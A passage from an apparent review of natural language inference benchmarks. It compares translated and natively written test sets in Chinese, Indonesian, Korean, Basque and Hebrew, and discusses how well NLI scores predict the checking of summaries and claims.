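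The back-translated Chinese instructions gave better results than the ones translated from English for all five models that Chen and colleagues compared. For the four largest models, averaged over two translation systems, back-translating the Chinese instructions lowered scores by about 1.1 points, and replacing their content with translated English content lowered scores by about 1.4 more. These figures don't clearly support Chen and colleagues' inference that missing local knowledge does more harm than translation defects.

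These results don't support a general rule about whether to train on translated text. *Understanding Translationese in Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2022) reports that training on translated text harms summarization systems in real use but can help considerably in languages with little data. On XNLI, a model may improve by adapting to the test set's translations, and the Spanish results suggest that this gain may disappear on text originally written in the target language.

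### Inherited cues and meaning errors

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, examine Chinese versions of two English benchmarks outside NLI: the exam benchmark MMLU and the reading-comprehension test Belebele. They ask how a model's score on a translated test differs from its score on a hypothetical version of the same items in natural Chinese, and divide the difference into two parts:

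translated score − natural score = T + E

T is the gain in score from English cues that survive translation, and E is the change in score, normally negative, from translation errors that distort the meaning. Neither can be observed directly, because the natural version does not exist, and even if it did, comparing scores would give only the sum of T and E. A difference of zero could mean that translation had no effect, or that inherited cues added 4 points and errors removed 4.

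The formula also leaves out the effect that Artetxe and colleagues found. A correct translation can replace a word shared by the premise and hypothesis with a synonym in one of them, and a model may then miss the entailment. The score falls even though the meaning is intact and the model has gained no cue. For XNLI, the formula would need a third term to account for such drops.

In one of several indirect measurements, Lin and colleagues had three OpenAI models answer questions in the original English and in English that had been translated into Chinese and back. The models scored 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 4.4. Excluding one model that often returned no readable answer, the difference was 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. Lost cues would produce such a difference, but so would mistakes or awkward phrasing from the extra translation.

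### Rewriting the Chinese

Lin and colleagues' most direct test changed only the Chinese wording of each question and kept its content. They asked a language model, deepseek-chat, to rewrite 119 translated MMLU questions in more natural Chinese without changing the meaning, difficulty or answer, and then compared models' accuracy on the two versions. The main analysis covers five models. Two human reviewers checked 50 of the rewrites, and the last column includes only those that both accepted.

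| Questions | Change in accuracy, all 119 rewrites | Change in accuracy, 46 accepted rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 (−0.017 to 0.071) | +0.009 (−0.042 to 0.068) |
| Heavy English traces | +0.103 | +0.125 (0.000 to 0.281) |
| Light English traces | −0.015 | −0.023 (−0.062 to 0.008) |

A change of +0.103 means that accuracy rose by 10.3 percentage points after rewriting, which suggests that awkward translation was making these questions harder. If inherited English cues had been inflating scores, removing them should have lowered accuracy, so the result does not support that idea.

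However, the way Lin and colleagues chose the questions may explain the result. They classified questions by how the three OpenAI models answered them, not by measuring English traces in the text. A question counted as having heavy traces if all three models answered it correctly in English but at least one got it wrong in Chinese, and light traces if all three were right in both languages. On the "light" questions, those models therefore began with perfect scores and could only get worse. On the "heavy" ones, at least one model had just made a mistake, and a second attempt with almost any wording would probably have gone better. This selection would tend to produce a gain on the heavy group and a small loss on the light group even if naturalness made no difference.

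The rewriting also had problems. A second language model, GPT-4o, approved all 119 rewrites, but of the 50 that two human reviewers checked, one reviewer accepted 49 and the other 46. One of the reviewers was an author of the paper. One rewrite had dropped a list of statements that the question depended on, and another may have confused a half-sister with a stepsister. The two language models that wrote and approved the rewrites were also among the models tested.

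An earlier round of scoring seemed to show that rewriting affected English-centred and Chinese-centred models differently. Lin and colleagues traced this to a prompt error that printed each answer option's letter twice in the rewritten questions. After they fixed it, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The model glm-4.5 then gave a readable answer only 34% of the time, so they left it out of the main analysis. Including it raises the average gain on all questions from 0.025 to 0.039, and the range of the gain no longer includes zero.

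Lin and colleagues describe the rewriting test as a diagnostic rather than confirmation, which seems right. A stronger version would have Chinese readers rate how much each question sounds like a translation before any model answers it. It would also run the models twice on the unrevised questions to measure how much scores change without any rewriting.

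## Comparisons with benchmarks written in the language itself

Unlike rewriting a translated question, writing a new benchmark in Chinese or Basque changes the content as well as the wording, because different people write about different topics, from different sources and often under stricter instructions. If a model scores differently on the native benchmark and a translated one, translation is only one possible cause.

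### Native and translated training data in Chinese

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Chinese RoBERTa model separately on about 50,000 native Chinese pairs from OCNLI and on XNLI's 392,000 machine-translated Chinese pairs. On OCNLI's test set, the model scored 78.2% when trained on OCNLI and 70.4% when trained on XNLI. Training on both sets together gave 75.6%, less than training on OCNLI alone. Five students who labelled 300 of the test items scored 90.3% by majority vote.

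Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the native training data because the same group of students wrote the training and test hypotheses from the same sources. About 20,000 of the training pairs share a premise with a development or test pair. Removing these training pairs lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the smaller training set could account for that drop. But the other 30,000 pairs still reflect the students' writing habits.

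The result was different on an independent test of 514 diagnostic problems written by other Chinese linguists. RoBERTa scored 61.3% after training on OCNLI and 62.5% after training on the translation, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each native pair still seemed more useful for training, since about 25,000 of them were enough to match the performance from the whole translated set.

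Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, added three controls: a translated training set the same size as OCNLI, a larger diagnostic set of 2,122 pairs, and training on the original English data.

| Model | Training data | OCNLI development set | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 50,000 native Chinese pairs | 79.1% | 67.8% |
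| RoBERTa | 50,000 machine-translated pairs | 67.4% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | 390,000 machine-translated pairs | 70.3% | 67.7% |
| XLM-R | 50,000 native Chinese pairs | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| XLM-R | 390,000 machine-translated pairs | 72.6% | 60.9% |
| XLM-R | 390,000 original English pairs | 72.0% | 70.2% |
| XLM-R | native Chinese and 1.3 million English pairs | 82.2% | 74.9% |

With equal amounts of data, models trained on native data scored 11.7 points higher on OCNLI than models trained on translated data, but only 4.9 points higher on the diagnostic set. So perhaps half or more of the native advantage on OCNLI comes from the training and test data sharing the same writers and sources. This estimate is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty.

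The English results also suggest that translation is not the main problem on OCNLI. XLM-R scored about the same on OCNLI whether it had trained on MultiNLI in English or in machine-translated Chinese. If translation errors and translationese caused most of the 7-point deficit, training on the original English should have produced a clearly higher score, unless the switch of language lowered the score as much as translation did. The English and translated pairs share the same American sources and the same crowd workers' habits, which may matter more than translation.

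On the diagnostic set, however, XLM-R scored 9 points lower with the translation than with the English. RoBERTa scored as well with the full translation as with native data, so the drop depends on the model as well as the text.

Training on translated data also made models worse at handling antonyms. Hu, Zhou and colleagues built a Chinese antonym test, on which XLM-R scored 65.8% after training on English, 55.5% after training on the Chinese translation and 71.3% after training on OCNLI. The drop with translated data resembles the loss that Artetxe and colleagues found with Finnish.

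RoBERTa trained on the full translation did better than RoBERTa trained on OCNLI on a matching synonym test (99.8% against 73.7%) but worse on the antonym test (52.3% against 71.8%). It had learned from the translated data to answer "entailment" when one word changed, which is always right for the synonyms and always wrong for the antonyms. Its average over both tests was slightly higher (76.0% against 72.7%).

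XLM-R scored lower on two features peculiar to Chinese after training on OCNLI, which was written in Chinese, than after training on English MultiNLI. Hu, Zhou and colleagues wrote 251 pairs about four-character idioms, such as one that literally means "hit the grass, startle the snake" and refers to alerting an enemy through carelessness. XLM-R scored 73.9% on these after training on MultiNLI and 70.1% after training on OCNLI. On 198 pairs in which Chinese omits a subject or object, the scores were 86.4% and 79.6%.

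The English lead is uncertain because there are so few pairs. But XLM-R had evidently learned a good deal about these features from ordinary Chinese text before any NLI training. A test translated from English would not measure that knowledge because it contains few such idioms.

### Two groups of Indonesian writers

The Indonesian benchmark *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) offers a better control for the influence of the writers. Its premises come from Wikipedia, news and other websites. Twenty-seven computer science students wrote hypotheses for the training set and one test set. Five of the researchers wrote a second test set, aiming for varied and difficult inferences. Both test sets are native Indonesian, but only the first has the same writers as the training set.

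| Training data for XLM-R | Students' test | Researchers' test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,330 native pairs by the students | 82.3% | 70.3% |
| a similar number of machine-translated MultiNLI pairs | 76.7% | 71.1% |
| all of MultiNLI, machine-translated | 80.4% | 75.7% |

With equal amounts of data, the model trained on native Indonesian scored 5.6 points higher on the students' test and 0.8 points lower on the researchers' test. Its advantage seems to have come mainly from learning how these particular students wrote, since an advantage from the quality of the Indonesian should have appeared on both tests.

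On the researchers' test, the model trained on native data got 90.1% of the neutral pairs right but only 56.6% of the entailed ones, which suggests that it answered "neutral" too often. The researchers' entailed hypotheses also had less word overlap with their premises, averaging 21.1% compared with 31.8% for the students'. XNLI's translations had a similar effect on models trained in English, but the researchers' test was not translated.

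Translated training data may have helped because it included more entailed pairs with low overlap, which is also why back-translation helped on XNLI. Mahendra and colleagues suggest only that the translated examples resemble the researchers' items in some way. They did not test which feature mattered.

### Traces of English, and Korean readers' judgements

Native benchmarks also make oddities in translated ones easier to see. In the XNLI premise about Hawthorne and Pinckney Street, quoted earlier, the human translator handled "Street" inconsistently. "Pinckney Street" has the Chinese word for "street", but "Beacon Street" is left in English and followed by the Chinese word, so it reads "Beacon Street street". The hypothesis has "Main Street" entirely in English. A reader can work out what these mean, but a word that matches between premise and hypothesis in English may not match in Chinese.

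Another premise that Hu and colleagues quote begins with the Chinese verb for running a machine, followed by "Slient", misspelled and in Roman letters, and then "run Deep, run answer". The hypothesis means "secretly escape". The premise is mistranslated as well as foreign-sounding, and a Chinese reader has little basis for choosing any label.

The 11.6% figure given earlier for Chinese development examples with more than ten Roman letters probably covers the test set too, because the paper's count is 867, which is 11.56% of the 7,500 pairs in both sets combined.

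Sentences with these foreign names don't represent what Chinese speakers normally write. That is a stronger objection than the names' effect on scores, which none of these studies measured. The names don't necessarily lower scores, and a name that appears in Roman letters in both sentences may even be easier for a model to match than two different Chinese spellings of it.

Careful translation can still leave sentences that sound unnatural. *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) describes how an expert translated the English SICK dataset into Japanese to make *JSICK*, following instructions to write natural Japanese. Some sentences still sound unnatural for cultural reasons. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to test how models combine the meanings of words. Unnatural sentences matter less for that purpose than they would in a test of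 everyday Japanese.

In *KorNLI and KorSTS*, Ham, Choe and colleagues (2020) built KorNLI from machine-translated English training data and translated test sets. They call the test translation manual, but *KLUE* (2021), which introduces a set of benchmarks written in Korean, describes it as machine translation corrected by professionals. For a comparison in *KLUE*, four Korean linguistics students labelled 100 test pairs from KorNLI and 100 from KLUE's own NLI set, which they had not helped to build.

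| Result | KorNLI, translated | KLUE-NLI, native |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers that matched the official label | 64.5% | 91.0% |
| Pairs on which all four people chose the official label | 38% | 71% |
| Pairs on which nobody chose the official label | 10% | 0% |

The students often reported that they did not understand one of the sentences in a KorNLI pair. They answered "neutral" 56.75% of the time, although only about a third of the official labels are neutral. Poor translation would produce this excess, because people tend to choose "neutral" when they can't see how two sentences are related.

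But translation accounts for only part of the 26.5-point difference. The KLUE team trained its 11 writers carefully, had four other people check every pair, and removed pairs without a majority label. XNLI kept the writers' own labels, so a fairer baseline for KorNLI than 91% is 85.2%, the share of individual labels in English MultiNLI that matched the writer's. The loss would then be about 21 points, though this too is approximate because the comparison involves different annotators and only 100 pairs.

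### A native Basque test without the usual clues

The Chinese and Indonesian experiments changed the training data, but Heredia and colleagues kept it the same. They compared scores on their translated Basque test, which professionals had corrected, with scores on a small test originally written in Basque.

The premises in the native test come from a pool of 5,000 sentences collected from Basque news sites, all published after the text used to pretrain the models. The 207 sentences selected exclude questions, headlines and captions without verbs. Basque speakers then wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, which gave 621 pairs. The guidelines asked for creative hypotheses and warned against known clues, such as using negation to make contradictions.

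| Model | Training | Native accuracy | Change from corrected translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | English | 73.8% | −7.3 |
| XLM-R base | English | 65.3% | −8.1 |
| IXAmBERT | English | 64.0% | −8.5 |
| Multilingual BERT | English | 52.4% | −7.7 |
| XLM-R large | machine-translated Basque | 76.4% | −7.4 |
| RoBERTa-euscrawl | machine-translated Basque | 75.2% | −7.8 |
| BERTeus | machine-translated Basque | 68.4% | −10.6 |
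| IXAmBERT | machine-translated Basque | 65.6% | −10.3 |
| Multilingual BERT | machine-translated Basque | 62.8% | −12.0 |
| Latxa | none (prompted) | 53.3% | +2.4 |
| BLOOM | none (prompted) | 49.8% | +0.3 |
| XGLM | none (prompted) | 46.5% | −1.6 |

The fine-tuned models lost an average of 8.9 points, which the paper rounds to about 10, while the prompted models hardly changed. Heredia and colleagues attribute the loss to the native set's weaker clues and its references to Basque culture. They think the prompted models avoided it because they had no NLI training examples to learn clues from.

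The prompted scores are weak evidence for this, because these models were not far above chance to begin with. XLM-R large, trained on English, beat chance by 47.8 points on the translation and 40.5 on the native set, so it lost about 15% of its advantage over chance. If Latxa had lost the same share, its score would have fallen by less than 3 points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 4 points on its native score.

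Some of the clues did weaken in the texts themselves. The next table compares how often the negation word *ez* occurs, how long the hypotheses are, and how well XLM-R large predicted each label after training on translated Basque.

| Measure | Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ez*, share of all words | corrected translation | 0.58% | 0.33% | 1.61% |
| | native | at most 0.24% | 0.37% | 0.45% |
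| Average length in tokens | corrected translation | 8.15 | 9.31 | 8.73 |
| | native | 8.95 | 9.41 | 9.94 |
| F1 score | corrected translation | 83 | 80.7 | 87.7 |
| | native | 71.2 | 73.9 | 80.3 |

In the translated test, *ez* is almost five times as common in contradictions as in neutral hypotheses. In the native test, the two rates are close, although each is based on fewer than ten uses. Lexical overlap is highest for entailment in the translated test, but in the native test it is about equally high for entailment and contradiction, and lower for neutral pairs.

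The F1 score fell by 11.8 points for entailment and by about 7 for each of the other labels. The change in overlap fits this better than the loss of the negation clue does, because high overlap no longer distinguishes entailed hypotheses from contradictions. If losing the negation clue were the main cause, the score should have fallen most for contradictions. Nobody ran a hypothesis-only classifier on the native pairs, so the strength of their remaining clues is unknown.

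Removing clues does not necessarily produce low scores. For KLUE-NLI, researchers trained a model on hypotheses alone and selected test items for which its predictions were closest to an even split between the labels. They measured the distance from that split by cross-entropy, which for a hypothesis h is

−⅓ × [ ln p(entailment | h) + ln p(neutral | h) + ln p(contradiction | h) ]

This measure is lowest, at ln 3, when all three probabilities are one third. *KLUE* averaged it over the three hypotheses for each premise and drew the development and test sets from the 20% of these premise groups with the lowest averages. Its best model still scored 89.8% on the test set. That model had trained on native pairs by the writers of the test set, whereas the Basque models had trained on MultiNLI, in English or translated.

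That difference may explain much of the Basque result. Unlike XNLI, the native Basque test has different writers from MultiNLI and contains only news. A model trained on MultiNLI would therefore probably lose accuracy on it even if the language and culture made no difference.

The effect of culture on accuracy is harder to assess, because Heredia and colleagues did not compare pairs with and without cultural references. The words for "in Basque", "Basque" and "from Bilbao" are among the most common in the native hypotheses, but a reference to Bilbao makes a pair difficult only if the inference depends on knowing something about the city.

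Having professional translators put the 621 native pairs into English could help separate these causes. If an English-trained model's accuracy fell just as much from XNLI's English to the translated pairs, the Basque language would be an unlikely cause. If its accuracy recovered, the new topics and writers could not explain the whole loss.

The experiment with 15 training languages gives one indication that translation does matter. XLM-R base trained on original English scored 0.8 points below the average for the 14 machine-translated training sets when tested on the uncorrected translation. It scored 0.7 points above that average on the corrected version and almost 3 points above it on the native test, where English was the best training language. Similarly, in the Spanish experiment by Artetxe and colleagues, the benefit of translated training data largely disappeared on text first written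 in Spanish.

Heredia and colleagues instead emphasise shared vocabulary and similarity between languages. Basque has many Spanish loanwords, which would explain why machine-translated Spanish came a close second on the native test, at 65.0%. Both effects could be present.

### Hebrew pairs built from other tasks

Writing a large native benchmark is expensive, so Keinan and Tsarfaty converted existing Hebrew datasets into NLI pairs. Their benchmark, HEntailment, has 173,460 pairs from two question-answering datasets, two collections of summaries and one of paraphrases. The premises are original Hebrew text, and each label has its own procedure.

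The entailed pairs use relations already present in the original datasets. A summary should follow from its article, and a paraphrase from the sentence it restates. For question-answering data, the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite combines each question and its correct answer into a statement that should follow from the passage. The model wrote about 57% of the entailed hypotheses this way, so "native" describes the premises better than the hypotheses.

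To create a contradiction, a program edits an entailed hypothesis, for example by replacing a person or place with another, changing a number, or turning an adjective into its opposite. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, keeps the edit only if the result is grammatical and appears to contradict the premise. Keinan and Tsarfaty dropped six kinds of edit, including negating the verb, because a hypothesis-only classifier could recognise them too easily.

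For neutral pairs, the program attaches a hypothesis from a different document that is similar in topic, up to a limit, so that a model can't identify these pairs from a difference in topic alone. Because the same sentences serve as entailed hypotheses in other pairs, their wording is weak evidence of the label. A fine-tuned hypothesis-only classifier scored 42.4% on HEntailment, compared with 57.8% on the machine-translated HebNLI.

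Two Hebrew speakers labelled 315 pairs without seeing the official labels. They matched 88% and 91% of the entailment labels and 96% and 94% of the neutral ones, but only 63% and 81% of the contradictions. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The premise says inflation reached 66% in 1952, and the edited hypothesis says it was 66% in 1949. HEntailment labels this a contradiction, but both statements could be true, so a strict reader would answer "neutral".

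### Transfer between native and translated Hebrew

Keinan and Tsarfaty then tested transfer in both directions. They fine-tuned six generative models on 3,000 pairs from each HEntailment source in turn and tested them on HebNLI. In the other direction, they fine-tuned the models on 15,000 HebNLI pairs and tested them on the five parts of HEntailment. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from each model's score before fine-tuning.

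| Model | Native training, HebNLI test | HebNLI training, native tests | Neutral native pairs called contradictions, before and after HebNLI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DictaLM 3.0 1.7B | +0.09 | +0.19 | 6%, 30% |
| DictaLM 3.0 24B | +0.05 | +0.07 | 14%, 30% |
| Hebatron | +0.02 | +0.01 | 19%, 40% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.02 | −0.26 | 2%, 75% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | +0.03 | −0.28 | 3%, 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.08 | −0.29 | 3%, 59% |

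Training on native pairs raised the average score on HebNLI by 0.06 to 0.08 when the pairs came from question answering or paraphrases. Pairs from the two summary collections lowered it by 0.11 and 0.02. The source task therefore mattered at least as much as whether the text was native.

Training on HebNLI raised the scores of the three models that had started lowest and sharply lowered those of the three strongest. Most of the loss was on neutral pairs. The strong models had rarely labeled these pairs as contradictions before the training, but afterwards they did so for well over half of them. They were still much better at telling entailment from contradiction, where their accuracy fell by only 0.02 to 0.11.

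Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that native and translated data are not reliable substitutes for each other. The result supports this, but it doesn't show that translation caused the losses, because the datasets also differ in their neutral hypotheses. HebNLI's neutral hypotheses, inherited from MultiNLI, usually add a detail to the premise's situation, whereas HEntailment's come from other documents and may describe a similar but different event.

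This is the same problem as in the example of the two sinking boats. A model that treats both sentences as describing one event will label differing details a contradiction; otherwise it will label the pair neutral. Training on HebNLI may have led the strong models to treat sentences as describing one event, and their answers would then be marked wrong where HEntailment's label is neutral. Keinan and Tsarfaty recognise that the two benchmarks follow different conventions here, but did not test which is better.

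Fine-tuning the same models on the English originals of those 15,000 HebNLI pairs would be a useful check. If they made the same errors on HEntailment, MultiNLI's convention would be a more likely cause than Hebrew translationese. The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, had selected which contradictions to keep, which probably raised its score before fine-tuning and so made its loss larger. However, the other two strong models lost almost as much.

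Transfer between the two Hebrew benchmarks was also poor, even though both were translated from English. Training on HebNLI raised scores by an average of 0.20 on HebNLI but only 0.07 on LCHAIM. Training on LCHAIM lowered scores on HebNLI by 0.03.

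## Whether scores predict performance on text outside the benchmark

NLI models are used to check whether a summary is faithful to its article or whether a source supports a claim. Benchmark scores are also meant to help people choose a model for a particular language. Critics of translated benchmarks argue that the scores are misleading for both purposes. Most of the evidence on checking real claims comes from English, so it bears more on how SNLI and MultiNLI were made than on their translations.

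### From one NLI benchmark to another

Models can transfer poorly between NLI benchmarks even without translation. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested each on the benchmark it was trained on, the other one, and SICK.

| Training data | Test | BERT | Five other models |
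|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.4% | 86.1–88.6% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 75.5% | 55.7–64.2% |
| SNLI | SICK | 56.9% | 53.1–56.7% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 84.0% | 73.1–80.2% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 80.4% | 63.8–69.1% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 55.0% | 47.9–54.1% |

On average, models scored 24.9 points lower on another benchmark than on the one they were trained on. This average reflects both poor transfer and differences in difficulty between benchmarks. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored only 3.6 points lower on SNLI, but SNLI is the easier test, and BERT trained on SNLI scored 10 points higher on it. On MultiNLI, BERT trained on SNLI scored 8.5 points lower than BERT trained on MultiNLI. The other five models lost 16 to 22 points when compared in this way, even though SNLI and MultiNLI have almost the same instructions and label definitions.

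Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at some of the errors on SICK and concluded that it defines contradiction more narrowly than MultiNLI does, closer to formal logic. If so, a model that learned MultiNLI's convention would lose points on SICK without reasoning any worse. They didn't train any model on SICK, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Claims that nobody wrote to order

Workers deliberately wrote about a third of MultiNLI's hypotheses to contradict the premise, but most false statements outside a benchmark are accidental. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a summarization program. The original article said that Prince George would soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth. The summary said that Prince George was "due to give birth to her second child".

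This error contains no "nobody" or "never", so the negation clue doesn't help detect it. Nearly every word comes from the article, so a model that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment will accept the sentence. The labels also differ, since a summary that adds something the article never mentions would be neutral in NLI terms but still an error to a reader.

The share of false statements differs too. Falke and colleagues had crowd workers check 100 news summaries from each of three programs, and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. This matters because a checker that looks good on a balanced test can be much less useful when errors are rare. If a share p of the summaries are wrong, and the checker flags a share r of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones, then the share of flagged summaries that are really wrong is

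p × r / [ p × r + (1 − p) × f ]

Suppose a checker flags 74% of wrong summaries (r = 0.74) and 26% of correct ones (f = 0.26). If half of all summaries are wrong, 74% of its warnings are justified. If 26% are wrong, half of its warnings are justified, and if 8% are wrong, only a fifth are.

### NLI models as checkers of summaries

Falke and colleagues tested whether NLI models could pick out correct summaries. For each sentence s of a summary, they took the highest entailment probability N(d, s) that the model gave for any sentence d of the article. They then averaged over the summary's n sentences:

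score = (1/n) × Σ max over d of N(d, s)

The first test used 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries, at least one correct and one incorrect. In the second, the model compared a correct and an incorrect summary sentence for the same source sentence, across 373 pairs.

| Model | NLI accuracy | Chose a wrong summary | Ranked the wrong sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | 42.6% |
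| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MultiNLI) | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| SSE | 73.7% (MultiNLI) | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT | 83.6% (MultiNLI) | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Summarizer's own first choice | – | 42.1% | – |
| Random choice | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| People | – | – | 16.1% |

Falke and colleagues conclude that NLI accuracy does not carry over directly to this task. They are right about absolute accuracy, since even the best model made twice as many mistakes as people on the sentence pairs. They are less convincing when they claim that the order of the models doesn't carry over either, because they compare accuracies from two different benchmarks. Among the models scored on SNLI, the more accurate one did better on the sentence pairs, and the three scored on MultiNLI also ranked as expected. The only exception within a benchmark is on whole summaries, where InferSent beat SSE.

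Several of the differences are also small enough to be chance. BERT replaced a wrong summary with a correct one 25 times and did the reverse 10 times, which is unlikely to be chance, but the counts for ESIM were 23 and 20, which could be. When Falke and colleagues tried ESIM on 100 new articles, the share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 changes for the better and 14 for the worse. This is not evidence of either harm or benefit. They did not have BERT available for this test.

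Other approaches soon did better on the 373 sentence pairs. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes a method that generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. The method beat the MultiNLI-trained models. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports an improvement from training on ANLI, the benchmark for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model.

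The most useful follow-up, *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), combines six datasets of news summaries that people had checked. The share of correct summaries in these datasets ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%, so the paper uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct summaries that a method accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. A method that gives every summary the same answer scores 50%.

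One example shows why premise length matters. An article has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which is wrong. An NLI model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When the model instead compared each summary sentence with each article sentence, the highest entailment probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. These average 0.67, and the 0.04 is for the incorrect sentence.

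Across the six datasets, a MultiNLI-trained model scored 56.4% with whole texts and 70.3% with separate sentences. Laban and colleagues attribute earlier failures to using whole texts with NLI models trained mostly on single sentences. This can't explain the results of Falke and colleagues, who had already split the texts and used the same formula as the simpler of the two in *SummaC*. The two studies did use different NLI models, and the next table shows how the formula performed with different models.

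| NLI model | Training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | SNLI | 56.9% |
| Large pretrained model | SNLI | 66.6% |
| Large pretrained model | SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI | 69.9% |
| Large pretrained model | MultiNLI | 70.9% |
| Large pretrained model | MultiNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset | 72.1% |

Trained on the same data, the pretrained model scored almost 10 points higher than DAM, which is also the weaker of the two on SNLI. This is evidence that benchmark progress carries over to real summaries, at least for large differences between models. A version that learned from 10,000 artificial examples how to combine the sentence scores reached 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best method without an NLI model.

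*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) covers scientific articles and government reports as well as news. With the whole document as the premise, most faithful sentences got entailment scores close to zero, the opposite of the mistake in the *SummaC* example. All the methods tested also gave fairly high scores to sentences with a wrong reference, such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person. The paper attributes part of the problem to a bias towards copied wording, which is the same overlap shortcut seen earlier.

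### Pairs found instead of written

Some datasets avoid using hypotheses written for the task. For *SCITAIL*, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) turned school science questions and their correct answers into statements to use as hypotheses, and took sentences from the web as premises. They had planned a contradiction label but dropped it because contradictions were very rare in a trial. In XNLI, a third of the pairs are contradictions.

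DAM scored 72.3% on SciTail, where always choosing the more common of the two labels scores 60.3%. A simple model based on shared words and phrases scored only two points lower than DAM, and training on the much larger SNLI did not help. Although SciTail uses natural sentences, word overlap is still a clue to the label. On average, 67% of the content words in an entailed hypothesis also appear in the premise, compared with 48% for a neutral one, and the figures for SNLI are almost the same (65% and 45%).

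SciTail is also cleaner than the text it was drawn from. For the questions with at least one supporting sentence, workers judged about 60,800 retrieved sentences, and Khot and colleagues left out 33,792 of them because the workers disagreed or the sentence gave only partial support. A program that answers science questions would have to handle those sentences too.

Hayashibe (2020), in *Japanese Realistic Textual Entailment Corpus*, did something similar with sentences from Japanese hotel reviews. Random pairs were almost never entailed, so a program matched sentences with similar meanings or similar spelling, and people labelled 35,000 of these pairs as entailed or not. In one non-entailed pair, the premise is that a hotel is irresistible for people who love reading, and the hypothesis is that it is irresistible for people who love bread.

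A BERT model trained on such pairs reached an F1 score of 94.1 for entailment on the test pairs, where always answering "entailment" would give about 74. Naturally occurring text is evidently not inherently hard, at least for a model pretrained and fine-tuned on the same kind of text. Hayashibe then searched a million more pairs for the 10,000 on which the model's predictions were least certain. The model scored 61.7 on the test portion of these, barely above the 60 for always answering "entailment". Training on such examples, plus some that a language model had altered, raised the score to 82.5. Hayashibe chose natural sentences to avoid the biases of sentences written for a dataset, but did not run a hypothesis-only test to check whether this worked.

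Of these datasets, *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to real fact-checking. Its hypotheses are sentences from English Wikipedia, and its premises are the web pages those sentences cite. A language model split each sentence into about three smaller claims, and crowd workers judged whether the cited page supported each one. In the development set, the evidence fully supported 33.0% of the sentences, partly supported 54.7%, and did not support 12.3%. In an ordinary NLI dataset, the last two groups would usually both be labeled neutral, but an editor needs to tell them apart.

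These percentages don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues kept only 16.3% of their original sentences. One of their filters removed a sentence if an NLI model had judged all of its smaller claims to be entailed. When they tested models, they asked only whether the evidence fully supported the claim.

| Model and training data | Evidence read at a time | Whole sentences | Smaller claims |
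|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | one sentence | 35.8% | 57.9% |
| T5-3B, ANLI | one sentence | 41.9% | 71.8% |
| T5-3B, ANLI | passage of up to 256 tokens | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| T5-3B, ANLI and then WiCE | passage of up to 256 tokens | 79.1% | 85.0% |
| People | – | 92.0% | 94.4% |

The MultiNLI model's accuracy on whole sentences was 35.8%, far below the 67% that always answering "not supported" would score. Its accuracy and its F1 score of 46.5 imply that it called almost nine sentences in ten "supported". The scoring method probably contributed, because it used the highest score for any part of the evidence. The evidence averages about 120 sentences, and one stray high score among them is enough to produce a "supported" answer.

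Checking a claim against one source sentence at a time worked well for summaries but badly for Wikipedia sentences, probably because a supported or partly supported Wikipedia sentence draws on about three sentences of its source, and no single one of them entails all of it. The inferences may also be harder. In a sample of 50 such claims, 68% required some inference about the situation, compared with 24% in the older fact-checking dataset FEVER.

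Kamoi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 items with the right evidence already picked out. It scored 92% on the smaller claims, close to people, but 77% on whole sentences, where the fine-tuned T5-3B model scored 88%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results for older models still show that a model with a good MultiNLI score was not necessarily a usable fact-checker, and that training on harder or more similar data, with longer passages, closed much of the gap.

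*TRUE* (2022) followed the same approach on a larger scale, with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on ANLI. The model takes the source text as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. Kamoi and colleagues note that it did best in many of the settings where models were tested without further training.

### Hebrew articles and their summaries

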